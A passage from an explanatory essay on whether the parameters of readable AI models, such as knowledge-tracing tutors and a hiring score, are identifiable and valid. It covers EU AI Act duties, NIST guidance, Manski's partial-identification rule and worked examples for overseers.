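The forecast depends only on p(o), so it is equally accurate under all three theories. More personnel records would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not determine the middle columns.

This argument allows any relation between the hidden trait and the records, so it shows that some assumption has to connect them, not that a particular model has failed. BKT's parameters, for example, are identifiable from full answer sequences only because of the model's assumptions, which were false for the simulated pupils who learned gradually. Mukundan and colleagues accept that assumptions can make some quantities identifiable, but they want the institution to state and defend its assumptions.

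A weight can also be identifiable and still invite the wrong reading. Suppose a university predicts students' marks from an admission test, X₁, and leaves out the quality of their schools, X₂. If the weights in the full formula would be β₁ and β₂, the weight on the test in the shorter one is

b₁ = β₁ + β₂·Cov(X₁, X₂)/Var(X₁)

If β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is 0.4 and the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.5, the weight is 0.5. An estimate from unlimited data would also be 0.5, and the university could use it to predict marks. But two-fifths of the weight reflects schooling, so an admissions officer who took a low score as a sign of limited capacity to learn would be penalising applicants for the schools they attended.

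### What follows when the evidence fails

Mukundan and colleagues describe four possible findings and a different response to each. The last column applies their scheme to models from earlier sections and to the hiring case.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | A score for general "job suitability" |
| The claim is meaningful but lacks evidence | Get evidence, narrow the use or hold off | A guess rate fitted only to class averages |
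| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | Forecasting class accuracy from the same averages |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | Suspend use and review past decisions | A slip rate for pupils who never slip |

In the hiring case, the assessor would make the firm withdraw the claim about diligence everywhere, including in its guidance to managers and the reason codes attached to rejections. The firm could not reject applicants automatically until it had evidence about the people who actually apply and about the effects of the policy. An applicant could also explain a gap in her career. Her explanation might show that the model had compared her with the wrong people, though it wouldn't give the firm a new probability.

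Some claims would pass. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects a diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and researchers checked the software against eye specialists' grading, so the output plausibly represents what it is named for. The software would still need testing in any clinic that uses it.

### What European law and American guidance require

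The EU AI Act already requires some of this. Its most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring and education. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 10 requires providers to address their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and remember that people tend to over-rely on such systems. Article 15 of the original Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.

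None of these articles mentions identifiable parameters. A tutoring company could publish BKT's equations, its four fitted values and its accuracy, and appear to have met the duties on transparency and accuracy. But after a child answers three questions correctly, the estimate of the child's knowledge is 0.96 with Beck and Chang's Guess setting and 0.46 with their Reading Tutor setting, although both settings fit the class curve. A teacher can hardly interpret "96% likely to know this" correctly without knowing about the 0.46. The clauses on measurement assumptions and correct interpretation therefore give an overseer the best grounds for asking about identifiability. However, Article 10 sets no standard for how well a provider must support its assumptions, a gap that a Validity Case would fill.

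It is also uncertain which tutors count as high-risk. The Act's list, which Media and Learning (2026) reproduces, covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes in schools, including when the results steer a pupil's learning. That seems to describe a tutor that stops practice when its estimate of mastery reaches 0.95. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page lists as high-risk a learning assistant whose reports influence grades, but not one that adjusts the pace for neurodivergent students without grading them or assessing their learning. A mastery tutor that assesses learning but doesn't affect grades falls between these two examples. Hiring is clearer, because the Commission treats a system that evaluates job candidates as high-risk.

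Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start for AI used in hiring and education, and postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. The Omnibus changed other parts of Article 10 but not the clause on measurement assumptions.

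*Article 86* also gives people affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. This right has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page, but the rules that define "high-risk" start later, so its present reach is unclear. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. A rejected applicant who received only the formula could check the arithmetic, but to challenge the claim about diligence, she would also need the firm's evidence that the score measures it.

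American guidance is voluntary, but its content is closer to the Validity Case. NIST, the US standards institute, lists "valid and reliable" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, so a readable formula would satisfy at most one of them. Its playbook, *Measure*, suggests testing whether a system is fit for purpose and works as claimed, and whether measurements made in one setting carry over to others. Mukundan and colleagues report that the playbook also discusses stand-ins for traits such as honesty and "hireability". NIST is revising the framework behind the playbook.

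### Deciding when the data leave a range

Data can confine a quantity to a range without determining its value, which economists call partial identification. For such cases, Mukundan and colleagues use a rule from the economist Charles Manski, which asks whether the proposed action would be justified at every value in the range. If it would, the exact value isn't needed. If it wouldn't, the institution can't settle the matter by picking the value that suits it.

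The hiring example shows where such ranges come from. Suppose the firm hired 40% of past applicants with low scores, and half of them stayed for a year. It doesn't know whether the other 60% would have stayed. If it had hired everyone with a low score, the share staying could have been anywhere from 20%, if none of the others had stayed, to 80%, if all of them had. If low scorers are worth hiring when at least 60% would stay, the range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the records don't justify rejecting low scorers. If the firm had hired 90% of them and half had stayed, the range would be 45% to 55%, and it could defend rejecting them on retention alone.

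Assumptions can also narrow the range. If the firm assumes that the people it turned down would have been no more likely to stay than those it hired, the top of the first range falls from 80% to 50% and rejection looks justified. But that justification depends on the assumption, which would be wrong if, say, recruiters had favoured graduates of famous universities who soon moved on.

### Twenty-one, 25 or 29 exercises

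Beck and Chang's three tied settings call for 21, 25 or 29 practice opportunities before 95% of a class knows the skill. A school that has to choose one number for everyone faces these outcomes:

| True setting | Know the skill after 21 | After 25 | After 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95.2% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| Guess | 93.0% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Reading Tutor | 89.2% | 92.9% | 95.3% |

The number of exercises needed is between 21 and 29, depending on the setting. Manski's rule therefore supports doing at least 21 and no more than 29, but it doesn't settle whether to stop or continue between those numbers.

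A school that insists on 95% in every case has to choose 29 exercises per pupil. For a class of 100, that means 800 more exercises than stopping at 21. About six more pupils will learn the skill if the Reading Tutor setting is true, and about three more if the Knowledge setting is. In a course with 50 skills and one-minute exercises, each pupil would spend nearly seven extra hours practising. They might learn more by spending that time on the next topic.

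If the school cares about both kinds of mistake, it can choose the number whose worst outcome is least bad. Count each unnecessary exercise as a cost of 1 and each missing one as a cost of c. The worst cost of choosing j exercises is the larger of j − 21 and c(29 − j), which is smallest when

j = (21 + 29c)/(1 + c)

If both mistakes are equally bad, j is 25. If a missing exercise is three times as bad, j is 27. Teachers have to supply c, and a sensible value would be higher for fractions, which later topics build on, than for a topic the course never returns to.

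This caution may be unnecessary if the tutor keeps each pupil's full sequence of answers, because the developers can use those sequences to distinguish the three settings. An overseer should ask them to try this before accepting eight extra exercises per skill.

### Questions for an overseer

An overseer can take the questions in an order that often allows an early stop:

1. *Which parameter or combination does the decision rely on?* The guess rate matters for a tutor that decides when practice stops, but not for one that only forecasts class accuracy.
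2. *Would perfect data of this kind determine that quantity?* Developers can check this before they collect anything.
3. *Do the actual records determine it closely enough?* A profile likelihood will show how far each parameter can move without spoiling the fit.
4. *What else influenced the value?* Priors, caps, starting points and penalties for long formulas can all decide between settings that fit equally well. The developers should change them and report what happens.
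5. *Does the quantity measure what its name suggests?* Shuffled data and simple baseline models can expose a name that the data don't support.
6. *Does the evidence cover the people and setting in question?* Records of employees may not describe applicants, and last year's pupils may have used different exercises.
7. *Would the decision be the same for every value that remains?* If it would, the institution can act without resolving the ambiguity.
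8. *What evidence would separate the remaining accounts, and what would it cost?* It might be a query on existing logs, a test after the school holidays or a count of mosquito larvae. If the institution has to decide before it can get that evidence, it should say who bears the cost of a mistake.

A readable formula helps most with the first two questions, because an outsider can often answer them from the equations alone. The others require the records or developers willing to refit the model.

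### Burden, caution and tested performance

Companies already complain about the paperwork. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. According to the Omnibus, compliance has been a heavier burden than expected because standards were late and national authorities were slow, not because of the substance of the rules. Requiring a separate argument for every claim would add to that burden. Mukundan and colleagues want the depth of review to rise with the stakes and the difficulty of the evidence, and they admit that nobody has yet tested whether Validity Cases improve decisions.

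Checking the equations of a small readable model takes little work. Gathering new evidence takes much more, and could be hard for a small company that makes school software. Such a company can often make a weaker claim instead. If its screen showed "likely to get the next question right" instead of "knows this skill", the company could test the claim with its own logs.

Caution can also harm people. If a regulator blocks the hiring score, the firm will still reject applicants, perhaps after interviews that nobody has validated. Mukundan and colleagues say that human procedures need the same scrutiny and that assessors should compare the options actually available. Assessors should make the same comparison when they apply the rule about ranges, because doing nothing is also an action. A health department that can't tell which dengue model is right may have to choose a control programme before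 the outbreak ends.

For some claims, a developer can rightly argue that parameters don't matter if the system works when people test it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) separates what evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra questions, from abstract abilities such as "mathematical reasoning". Mukundan and colleagues agree that a randomised trial can show that a system improves an outcome without anyone understanding how it works. A school could assign pupils at random to 21 or 29 exercises and test them a month later. If the Reading Tutor setting were true and the test measured knowledge perfectly, about 300 pupils per group would usually be enough to detect the difference, and nobody would need to know the guess rate.

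But the trial has to measure the right outcome. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students. Students given GPT-4 did better work during mathematics practice, but they did worse than a control group after the researchers took it away. Measuring only performance during practice would therefore have led to choosing the wrong product. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided the harm.

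Even a well-designed trial supports only the claim it tests. Suppose the employer ran one and found that rejecting low scorers raised retention. It could defend the policy on that ground, if the law allows it, but it couldn't tell a rejected applicant that she lacks diligence, because the retention figures would look the same if the employer were turning away its most diligent candidates.
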